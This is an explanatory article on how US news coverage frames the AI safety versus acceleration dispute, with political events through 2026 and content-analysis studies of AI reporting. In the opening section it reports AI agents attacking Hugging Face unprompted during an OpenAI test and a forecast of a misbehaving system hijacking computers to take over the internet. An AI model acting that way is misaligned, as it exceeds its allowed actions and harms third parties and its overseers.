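# How News Media Portray AI Safety and AI Acceleration in Political Coverage

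## The positions in the dispute and the concepts used to study news

Since 2023, politicians, companies and campaign groups in the United States have argued over how far government should control the development of artificial intelligence (AI). News outlets increasingly report the argument as a fight between two camps, one that wants stronger safeguards on the most advanced AI systems and one that wants developers to build faster under fewer legal limits. By 2026 the argument had become an election issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reported an NBC exit poll from the 3 November midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Few of those voters can have read the bills or the risk reports, so they probably know the dispute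 mostly from the news, which is a good reason to study the coverage as well as the policy. Most of the events and research are American, and the findings may not apply to countries with other parties and media.

### The safety position

The safety position holds that advanced AI could cause severe or catastrophic harm and needs safeguards, testing or slower development. Its best-known text is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. In it, the center urged the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. The statement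 does not explain how AI would cause extinction or propose a policy, which probably made it easier to sign.

Only longer texts explain how AI could cause harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons for alarm in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so their abilities could exceed what developers understand and control. The other is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei concedes that the damage was minimal, but he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable system misbehaving in the same way could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars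 in damage. This forecast is his own judgement, though the incident itself is documented. He also lists deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, where the AI does what a malicious person wants.

The policies that people draw from this range from disclosure requirements to bans. The mildest are transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois because it was still unclear what form the risks would take, and stricter rules might have missed the real dangers. He now wanted the largest models to be regulated more like aircraft. Outside evaluators would test them for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the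 other three), and government could block a model that failed. By September he was also asking for a slower pace of AI development, with independent evaluators inside each company and agreements among democracies and, where possible, with authoritarian states.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that the benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, takes nearly the opposite view. It regards human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development, and its research leaders would put the probability above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,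 by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications.

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released a statement in October 2025 that falls between these positions. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The full text, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, also requires strong public support. The signers cross party lines. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, names Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the right alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national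 security adviser.

People who hold the safety position sometimes criticize one another sharply. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger writing as thezvi, called the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and objected that the company is itself racing to build superintelligence. In January 2026, Amodei warned readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism". The executive whom reporters quote most readily for the safety position thus rejects the label "doomer", which opponents often apply to anyone who shares his concerns.

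### The acceleration position

The acceleration position holds that developers should build AI faster, with few new legal limits, for the sake of growth, human benefit or competition with China. Its moral argument is that if AI can cure diseases, delaying it harms the people it would have cured. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this argument further in his 2023 essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calling deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that favours the fastest possible technological development, makes similar arguments, but it is only one strand of the position, and most lobbyists and legislators do not use such language.

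Amodei accepts much of the premise. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The two sides tend to agree that AI will be enormously useful, but they disagree about how large the danger is and whether slowing down would reduce it or just give someone else the lead.

In legislatures the argument is drier. California's SB 1047, a bill of 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against "critical harms" such as mass-casualty events, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, set out the case against it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations predicted that it would hamper innovation and weaken American competitiveness, because it regulated how companies build a model rather than the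 harm that someone does with it. Others feared for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that few people would build on a model which its maker might have to switch off. (Amendments had by then limited some requirements to models that the developer still controls.)

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The group also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, says that a company operating in all 50 states faces a complicated set of requirements,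 and that small firms suffer most.

This argument leads to the demand for *preemption*, a federal law that overrides state laws. Proposals vary widely in strength. In 2025 industry's allies in Congress wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a milder version, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which one safety group still thought did too little about advanced AI. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explained that the bill would leave state protections for minors in place. It would therefore probably not affect online age verification, one of Schruers's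 main examples of conflicting state rules.

President Donald Trump's response to Amodei's proposal to slow down is an example of the China argument. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Accelerationists disagree among themselves about as much as safety advocates do, particularly over state regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), campaigns for light federal regulation with money from Andreessen and others. Yet NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now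 governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Companies fit the scheme badly. A reporter who places OpenAI under one position, for example, has to leave out some of what the company and its leaders have done. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement and later backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million and then withdrew a promise of $25 million more.

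### Present harms, and doubts about the technology

Many people in the debate belong to neither side. The present-harms position is the view that bias, surveillance, job loss and other current effects of AI matter most. Zoe Lofgren, a senior California Democrat in Congress, opposed SB 1047 on these grounds. According to Kohler, she thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to legislate on and wanted attention to go to discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. A tally of votes for and against would group her with Google and Meta, though her reasons were quite different. It would put the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, on the other side, because the group has fought every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025. People can also worry about both present harms and AI safety. The press release for the extinction statement called it crucial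 to address the harm that AI already does, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, pointed to other bills that dealt with the problems Lofgren listed.

A separate group doubts that AI is, or soon will be, as powerful as either camp assumes. If they are right, both a catastrophe and an economic boom are less likely. For their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold, often unsupported claims and little attention to the companies and institutions through which AI reaches people, and they want regulators to focus on those instead. Their literature search dates from September 2024, so the review could not cover the 2026 incidents Amodei relies on, but it is still a fair criticism of the scholarship up to then.

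### The political events that coverage followed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order under which developers of the largest models must share safety-test results with the government |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office |
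| 1 July 2025 | Senate votes 99–1 against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the largest models |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and bars states with "onerous" ones from certain broadband funds |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, also a transparency law |
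| 20 March 2026 | White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes to rewrite the bill so that stronger state laws survive |

Much of the table concerns preemption, but Congress had not enacted any by the end of November 2026. Sanders and Schneier (2026) could give a different impression when they wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the December order had "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. The order provides for lawsuits and withheld funding, which may well deter state legislatures, and Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State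 Authority in National AI Framework* reported that in late November governors of both parties were still asking Congress to preserve their authority.

### Concepts from communication research

*Agenda setting* is the influence of news on which issues people consider important, as distinct from their opinions about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972, after finding that the issues undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered central to the 1968 presidential campaign closely matched the issues their news sources had covered. If months of stories about data centers led voters in 2026 to treat AI as a major issue, that would be agenda setting, whether the stories made them like or dislike AI. The NBC exit poll is compatible with this but cannot establish it, because voters may also have noticed data centers being built nearby.

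A *frame* is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress in a story. The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account in 1993: by selecting and emphasising, a writer promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it and what somebody should do. Two outlets framed the one-sentence extinction statement differently on the same day without misreporting it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) presented it as a warning, which makes the technology the problem and government action the remedy. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, which suggests that the problem may be the companies and the sensible response is suspicion.

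Researchers of political news distinguish the *game frame*, which presents politics as a contest of winners, losers, money and tactics, from the *issue frame*, which focuses on what a policy would do. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked super PAC spending and described a lobby changing its tactics after a backlash from both parties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported what a Utah Republican, Schruers and a privacy advocate each thought preemption would do to child safety rules, small firms and the states' ability to respond to new risks. Readers of the spending story learn who is paying, which matters in a democracy, but the panel story better prepares them to judge whether preemption is a good idea.

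*False balance* means giving two claims equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. A reporter would create it by setting the trade group's $600 billion savings estimate beside an independent one and simply calling the savings disputed. Broadband Breakfast avoided this by telling readers that the figure rested on the group's own assumptions, an example of *weight-of-evidence reporting*, which presents a claim together with how much evidence or expert opinion supports it. This is harder to apply to claims about extinction from AI, because eminent researchers disagree and quoting two sides may accurately reflect their views.

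*Content analysis* is the systematic coding of a defined body of texts, by people or software, to count what they contain. The two headlines of May 2023 make a good example because they clash, so they cannot show how the press as a whole treated the statement. To find out, a researcher might collect every story about it from twenty newspapers over two weeks and write rules for sorting them into "warning", "marketing" and "other". Two people would apply the rules separately to see whether they agree, and the researcher would then count the stories in each category. The results depend heavily on which texts are chosen. Bareis and colleagues, who used a similar method for their review, began with 233 database entries and ended with 81 papers, each read by at least two of them. They left out blogs and books, where by their own account most of the debate takes place, so their criticisms apply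 to scholarly journals and may or may not apply to MIRI's website.

### How a frame differs from an error

An error is a statement that the record contradicts. The same review dates Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to August 2024, but he vetoed the bill on 29 September. On 11 September, Kohler described it as still on its way to the governor's desk. Changing "August" to "September" would correct the mistake.

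Misleading by selection is harder to identify, because every sentence may be true. After the midterms, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported in the headline of *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the super PAC "Whiffs On Risky Bets". The group had lost most of its competitive races, but 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, by NDTV Profit's count. Someone who read only the headline would think the group had lost badly, although the story mentioned dozens of winners further down. A headline that gave only the "41 of 48" figure would have misled in the other direction, since the group had put much of its money into safe seats. A reader needs both the overall count and the competitive results to judge how the group did.

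## What content analyses of AI coverage have measured

A single headline can show that one story misled readers by selection, but finding out whether the press does this often, or tends to favour one side, requires counting across many stories. Several research teams have counted which harms AI news mentions, whom it quotes, and whether it dwells on benefits or drawbacks. Their results often seem to conflict, mostly because they gathered different articles and coded them by different rules, so it helps to follow one study from its first search to its final percentages.

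### From web addresses to percentages

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined which AI harms news outlets report in six countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa) and whether the harms reported vary with an outlet's politics. They searched GDELT, a database of online news worldwide, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. That period includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024.

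To choose search terms, the researchers picked 31 frequent phrases by hand from New York Times articles about AI. They added nine more from news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The 40 terms include "ChatGPT" and "language model", but also "self-driving car", "facial recognition" and "virtual reality". Stories about virtual reality would be irrelevant to a study of the safety dispute. They are less of a problem in a study of AI harms in general, because a later step discards articles that mention no harm.

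The search returned 921,057 web addresses. The researchers kept the 178,172 that belonged to a published list of national news sites, which excluded aggregators and press-release services. Their software could copy the text of only 31,252 articles, or 17.5 percent, because the rest had disappeared from the web or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. This loss probably skews the sample towards free sites. The New York Times and the Washington Post still supplied 869 of the US articles, but the Wall Street Journal is not among the 18 US sites that supplied the most.

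GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, first identified 20,935 articles that described an effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then summarized each harm in these articles in one sentence, which produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles, and gave each harm a single label. The researchers grouped the results under the seven headings of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The headings are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction (people relying too much on AI, for example); socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

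The researchers checked each step against their own reading. They labelled 300 articles by hand, and GPT-4o scored 0.82 on F1 for deciding whether an article described an effect of AI. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model applies a label wrongly and when it misses a case. The researchers also compared 50 articles with the model's lists of harms and judged 48 of the lists accurate. Finally, they sorted 300 harms into the seven categories. GPT-4o averaged 0.90 on this task, ranging from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for system safety.

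These are good scores, but 300 harms across seven categories average about 43 each, so the perfect score may rest on a few dozen examples. The paper gives no figure for how often two researchers, coding separately, agreed. The researchers also tested the steps one at a time, so the combined error of all the steps is unknown.

The instructions given to GPT-4o, printed in the appendix, are another reason for caution. The researchers write that the model chose among the MIT catalogue's subcategories, but the printed instructions list 32 different labels, and the paper does not explain how these correspond to the seven headings. The definition of one label, "existential_threats", concerns unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, and repeats almost word for word the definition of another, "ethical_impact". This looks like a copying mistake. GPT-4o may well have relied on the label's name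 and ignored the definition, and the perfect test score for system safety suggests that little went wrong. Still, this category provides only a rough count of how much the press writes about extinction.

### Which harms left and right outlets report

Allaham and colleagues sorted 69 US outlets into five groups, from left to right, using political-leaning ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The percentages below cover only the 7,983 US articles that mention at least one harm. Across the six countries, about 40 percent of the collected articles mention a harm. An article can mention several kinds of harm, so the columns do not add up to 100.

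| Kind of harm | All US articles | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The remaining categories are system safety (20.1 percent of US articles), privacy and security (14.4 percent), and human-computer interaction (9.2 percent). Differences in coverage by political leaning are also statistically significant for these categories, but the published tables break them down only by country.

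The widest gap in mentions of socioeconomic harm is between right-center outlets, which mention it in 40.2 percent of articles, and right outlets, which mention it in 25.7 percent. This probably reflects in large part a difference between business magazines and political commentary sites, rather than between moderate and strong conservatives. Forbes and Fortune, which naturally write about jobs and markets, supply about four fifths of the right-center articles. The right group contains only about 460 articles, and more than three quarters of them come from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. NewsBusters is devoted to alleging liberal bias in the media, which helps explain why bias features heavily in the group's coverage.

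The study's chi-square test does not remove this difficulty. It checks whether counts differ by more than chance would produce, assuming that every article is independent of the others. Hot Air alone contributed 130 articles, and one site's articles share editors, writers and interests. The differences between the outlets in this sample are real, but they are weaker evidence about "the right-wing press" as a whole than the small probability values suggest.

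The same category can also cover very different stories. Under misuse, right outlets wrote that government might use AI to "push a leftist agenda" or clear conservative opinion from the internet. Left outlets wrote about AI spreading extremist content and false claims of voter fraud. Very few of the left outlets' articles warned that AI could advise terrorists on biological weapons, a warning central to the safety position. Much of the 43.1 percent figure for right outlets reflects worry about censorship, so it does not show that conservative media share Amodei's worry about misuse. Under discrimination, right outlets reported that Google's Gemini model had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color. Left outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match.

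System safety is the category closest to the dispute over advanced AI. In it, outlets on the right wrote about AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape human control, while outlets on the left wrote about chatbots whose guardrails people can easily break. The right's concern is consistent with Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signing the superintelligence statement, though it may surprise readers who expect conservative media to favour acceleration and dismiss talk of extinction. Allaham and colleagues give the outlets' topics as examples and do not count how often each appears. Their method also records a harm whenever an article describes it, so a column that mocks the idea of extinction could add to the total.

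The category is also broad, covering AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, systems that are unreliable or hard to explain, and the welfare of AI itself. A story about a chatbot that gets legal questions wrong counts the same as one about human extinction, so one cannot conclude that a fifth of US articles on AI harm dealt with catastrophic risk. The whole category appears in 2,366 articles across the six countries, under 8 percent of all the articles that the researchers managed to copy.

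Allaham and colleagues take the contrast between left and right as a sign that AI risk is becoming a political issue. Earlier British research, as they summarize it, gives mixed support. In 2018 Brennen found that right-leaning UK outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, discrimination and privacy. A few years later Roe and Perkins found no strong polarization in headlines. The American data are pooled over 34 months, so they show a difference between left and right but not whether it was growing.

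Comparisons between countries need even more caution. South African outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm most often, in 44.7 percent of articles, and Israeli outlets least, in 25.2 percent. The researchers suggest that South Africa's figure may reflect the importance of social justice there. But the South African sample has only 206 articles, 148 of them from the Daily Maverick, and the Israeli sample has 266, 190 of them from the Jerusalem Post. In the larger British sample of 2,114 articles, outlets mentioned misuse (38.0 percent) slightly more often than socioeconomic harm (36.8 percent). In the United States, misuse came well behind socioeconomic harm.

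Different categories give a different picture of much the same news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, used the same database and months but covered 27 countries and 42,853 articles. Of its six risk categories, existential risk ranked fifth, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. This ranking measures coverage of extinction fairly directly, whereas the other study's system safety category grouped extinction stories with software faults.

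### Who speaks

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) studied who speaks in coverage of AI. The researchers chose one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the Wall Street Journal and New York Post in the United States, the Guardian and Sun in Britain, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and BILD in Germany, and the Tages-Anzeiger and Blick in Switzerland. They searched for "artificial intelligence" in English and German in articles from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, leaving out "AI" because it also matched authors' initials. Of the 2,594 articles found, they kept the 1,588 that contained some interpretation of AI and excluded the rest, such as event listings and stories that only named an AI company.

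Eleven trained coders then marked every frame in each article and noted who put it forward. On a trial set of 110 articles, their agreement, measured by a kappa coefficient, was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers. Kappa corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce and equals 1 when coders always agree. These scores are satisfactory, but the coders still disagreed quite often about which frame a passage belonged to.

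By this count, journalists put forward 62.6 percent of the frames, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and other experts 6.3 percent. Politicians put forward only 3.2 percent, which suggests that these newspapers rarely treated AI as a political story in those two years.

The most common frame, at 35.5 percent, was progress, which usually presented AI favourably, as a practical help with everyday problems. Scientific and technical uncertainty followed with 16 percent and economic consequences with 13.1 percent. Ethics and morality was the least common of the six frames that the researchers had defined in advance. Business people and politicians tended to appear alongside the economic frame, and politicians also alongside the frame that calls for regulation or other public responsibility. Scientists tended to appear alongside "boon and bane", the frame that treats AI as either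 a panacea or the downfall of humanity.

When Zai and colleagues then analysed the same articles with software, politicians rose from 3.2 percent of speakers to 32.8 percent, and journalists fell from 62.6 percent to 14.6 percent. This happened because the software counted named people and organizations that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, whether or not they expressed a view on AI. It would count a minister who opens a research center, but not a reporter who explains the research without being named in the sentence. Someone with only the software's results would have concluded that politicians led the discussion.

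Hand coders also found mostly favourable versions of the progress and economic frames, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software had grouped words that tend to occur together into 100 topics and estimated the sentiment of each, and two of the researchers matched the topics to frames by looking at 15 typical words. This method can identify an article's subject fairly well, but it has trouble identifying which side a speaker takes. For example, a report that AI helps doctors find tumours is good news but contains many grim words. The safety and acceleration positions are also difficult to measure automatically, because both sides talk about catastrophe, China and cures for disease.

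### Quoted sources and the tone of a story

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined fewer articles in more detail. It covered the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, and included only articles that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Of these 208 articles, the Journal published 100, the Times 60 and the Post 48. Three graduate students coded 40 variables. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and which many researchers treat as a stricter standard.

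Overall, 46 percent of the articles stressed benefits and 37 percent stressed costs, but the newspapers differed widely. At the Journal, 58 percent of articles stressed benefits and 27 percent stressed costs, compared with 29 and 50 percent at the Post and 38 and 43 percent at the Times. If each newspaper counted equally, instead of in proportion to how much it published, the overall figures would be about 42 percent for benefits and 40 percent for costs. Most of the positive lean in the sample therefore comes from the Journal's larger output.

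The differences are even larger when the researchers sort articles by the people quoted. They call a source *invested* if that person has a stake in the AI product under discussion, so the term covers university scientists developing the product as well as company staff.

| Sources cited in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
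| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| Any politician or government source | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Any activist | 8 | 13% | 88% |

The first three rows divide up the whole sample, and the last two overlap with them. Reporters rarely quoted activists, so the percentages for activists mean little. The 35 articles with a politician or official leaned heavily towards costs, which suggests that these newspapers generally focused on problems when they covered AI as a political story.

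Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* argued that the choice of sources amplifies some voices and that a lack of variety reinforces itself. The figures are compatible with that argument, but they do not prove that sources determine an article's tone, because the subject could explain both. An article on a new product will probably be cheerful and quote the company, while one on wrongful arrests will be critical and quote lawyers. The researchers also found that reporters sometimes supply the criticism themselves. Of the New York Times articles that cited only invested people, 38 percent still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent at the Journal.

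Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, which they define as grand, enthusiastic claims combined with a rise in coverage, and found no strong sign of either. Most articles used no hype language, and where it occurred it was usually a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Language of disappointment, about AI falling short of earlier promises, was more common. Over half of the 208 articles mentioned technical shortcomings, while only five mentioned mass job losses and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were rare, and usually appeared when someone was criticizing them.

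### Responsibility and human-like language

An article's tone reveals little about whom it holds responsible, which is part of what Entman meant by a frame. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examined this question in New York Times and Wall Street Journal coverage of generative AI, which produces text and images. They found that societal and economic effects were the most frequent subjects, and that articles assigned responsibility for causing or solving ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. That presumably favours remedies such as laws or company policy over advice to be careful with chatbots. It does not show which laws the articles favoured, since federal preemption and strict state laws are both remedies at the level of society.

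Another suspicion about AI coverage is that reporters make machines seem alive, which feeds both excitement and fear. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) measured how common such language is in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. (Nguyen also worked on the study of the three American dailies.) They collected 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Of these, 1,631 (about 9 percent) dealt mainly with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The researchers hand-coded the 2,188 sentences they found in those articles with a language model as the grammatical subject.

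Of the articles on language models, 45.5 percent presented the model as an agent, something that acts. Only 8.8 percent went further and described it as having a mind, for instance by writing that it thinks or understands. These made up 0.8 percent of all the articles collected, and no sentence credited a model with feelings. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mental language more than others, but Nguyen and Wischnewski found no significant difference between world regions. Only about 6 percent of the sentences explicitly denied that the model had agency.

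They also examined the purpose of the sentences and found that human-like language sometimes repeats a company's account of its product and is sometimes just convenient shorthand. Critics use it too, as when they call chatbots "bullshitters". A count of human-like phrases alone would therefore be a poor measure of hype. It would also be a poor measure of alarm, because the coded sentences are about language models. They would presumably exclude a warning that "AI" might one day decide to remove humanity, which is the kind of human-like description that matters most in the dispute over safety.

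### Why some studies find hype and others caution

Sanguinetti reviewed research on AI in the news and described the coverage as speculative and centered on economics, with more critical views appearing as the technology advanced. Tech Policy Press argued that headlines both overstate AI's benefits and dramatize its dangers. Vicsek and colleagues found that the press was cautious and concentrated on everyday uses. These findings could all be true because they describe different things.

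The timing of the samples is part of the explanation. The three-newspaper sample covers a lull in AI coverage, which peaked in those papers in 2019, declined, and then shot up in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Zai and colleagues' European and American sample ends less than two weeks before that release. Neither sample shows how the press reacted to chatbots, the extinction statement or the fight over SB 1047. Research on the later period is divided. According to Vicsek and colleagues, some studies found more emphasis on risk after ChatGPT, while one preprint found that positive coverage still prevailed. They add that most of this research examined only headlines or parts of articles. Headlines are likely to be more dramatic than the text beneath them, so studies of headlines will tend to find more drama than studies of full articles.

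The choice of outlets matters as much. A sample with more Wall Street Journal articles will look more favourable to AI, and one without subscription newspapers will contain more free business and technology sites. The larger samples have the same problem because they give the most weight to the sites that publish most.

The studies also differ in what they count, which is the hardest difference to see. Suppose a newspaper covers the launch of an AI legal assistant. The company's chief executive calls it a revolution in the second paragraph, and the remaining twenty paragraphs cover court filings in which the product invented cases. Under the rules for the three American dailies, this is one article that stresses costs and contains a little hype. Zai's hand coders would record a favourable frame from a business person and several frames about uncertainty from a journalist. Allaham and colleagues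 would count the invented cases as a harm and discard the chief executive's praise, because they collected only negative effects. Nguyen and Wischnewski would look only for sentences in which the model does something, such as inventing a case. Each description would be accurate, but they could support headlines about a cautious press, an enthusiastic industry, a negative press or a press that personifies AI.

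*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) proposes four broad categories that could make studies comparable: how journalists conceive of a technology, how new it appears, what using it is like, and how they evaluate it. When researchers applied the model to British coverage of big data and generative AI, they found some frames in both, such as "revolutionary", and others in only one, such as "human-like" for generative AI. Shared categories would help researchers separate changes in the news from changes in method, though none of the four concerns what government should do.

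### The missing count of positions

None of the studies described here sorts stories or speakers by their position on safety and acceleration. The "boon and bane" frame used by Zai and colleagues comes closest. Its euphoric version resembles Andreessen's essay and its apocalyptic version resembles MIRI's warnings, but the frame records hopes and fears about the technology, not views about policy. Amodei, who expects AI to cure diseases but thinks it might escape control, would count on both sides. Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 because she cared more about deepfakes and lost jobs, would probably fall under a frame about damage or the economy, and her opposition to the bill would not be recorded.

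These studies support some limited inferences. Extinction and superintelligence were marginal subjects in three leading American dailies in the year before ChatGPT. Few of the interpretations of AI in eight newspapers up to late 2022 came from politicians. By October 2024, a fifth of US articles about AI harm touched on system safety in some form, but that category also included ordinary malfunctions. No dated sample above extends past 2024, so none covers the Senate vote on the moratorium, Trump's order against state laws, the super PACs or the incidents of 2026. The common impression that the press increasingly presents AI policy as a fight between two camps therefore rests on examples, and none of these studies has tested it with a count.

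A study that did so would collect stories that mention both AI and a law, regulation or election, from the extinction statement of May 2023 to the end of November 2026. It would draw on licensed archives, so that paywalls would not skew the sample, and take a fixed number of stories from each of perhaps 30 outlets, including local papers, news agencies and broadcast transcripts. For each attributed claim, coders would record who speaks, what that person wants government to do, and why. They would classify the position as safety, acceleration, present harms, doubt about the technology, a mixture, or none of these, and code the reason separately from the policy so that Lofgren and Google would not be counted as one camp. For each story, they would also note whether it follows the game frame or the issue frame, how many positions it reports, whether it uses "doomer" or a similar label, and whether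 an outside funder paid for the reporting. Two people who did not know the outlet would code several hundred stories separately and revise the rules until their agreement reached an alpha of at least 0.80 for each position. A language model would then code the rest. The researchers would test it on fresh stories that people had already coded, checking each position separately because a good average could hide a failure to recognize the rarer ones. They would publish results for each outlet before grouping outlets by leaning. The main measure would be the monthly share of stories in which speakers with three or more distinct positions appear as two sides. If that share rose as the midterms approached, the data would support the impression of a two-camp press, and if it stayed flat, the impression would probably come more from a few memorable stories.

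## How many positions become two camps

No researcher has yet counted how often the press sorts AI policy into two sides, but the words that make the sorting easy can be traced. "Doomer" and "accelerationist" began as slang in online arguments, and by September 2026 political reporters were using both as ordinary nouns. The articles below are examples, not a sample, so they show that a usage had reached the news by a given date and what readers of that story would have missed, but not how common the usage was.

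### Slang from inside the dispute

The accelerationists named themselves. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, dates the earliest known use of "e/acc" to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". They then wrote down their ideals, partly to stop people confusing them with effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good. Some effective altruists prioritize preventing catastrophes such as runaway AI.

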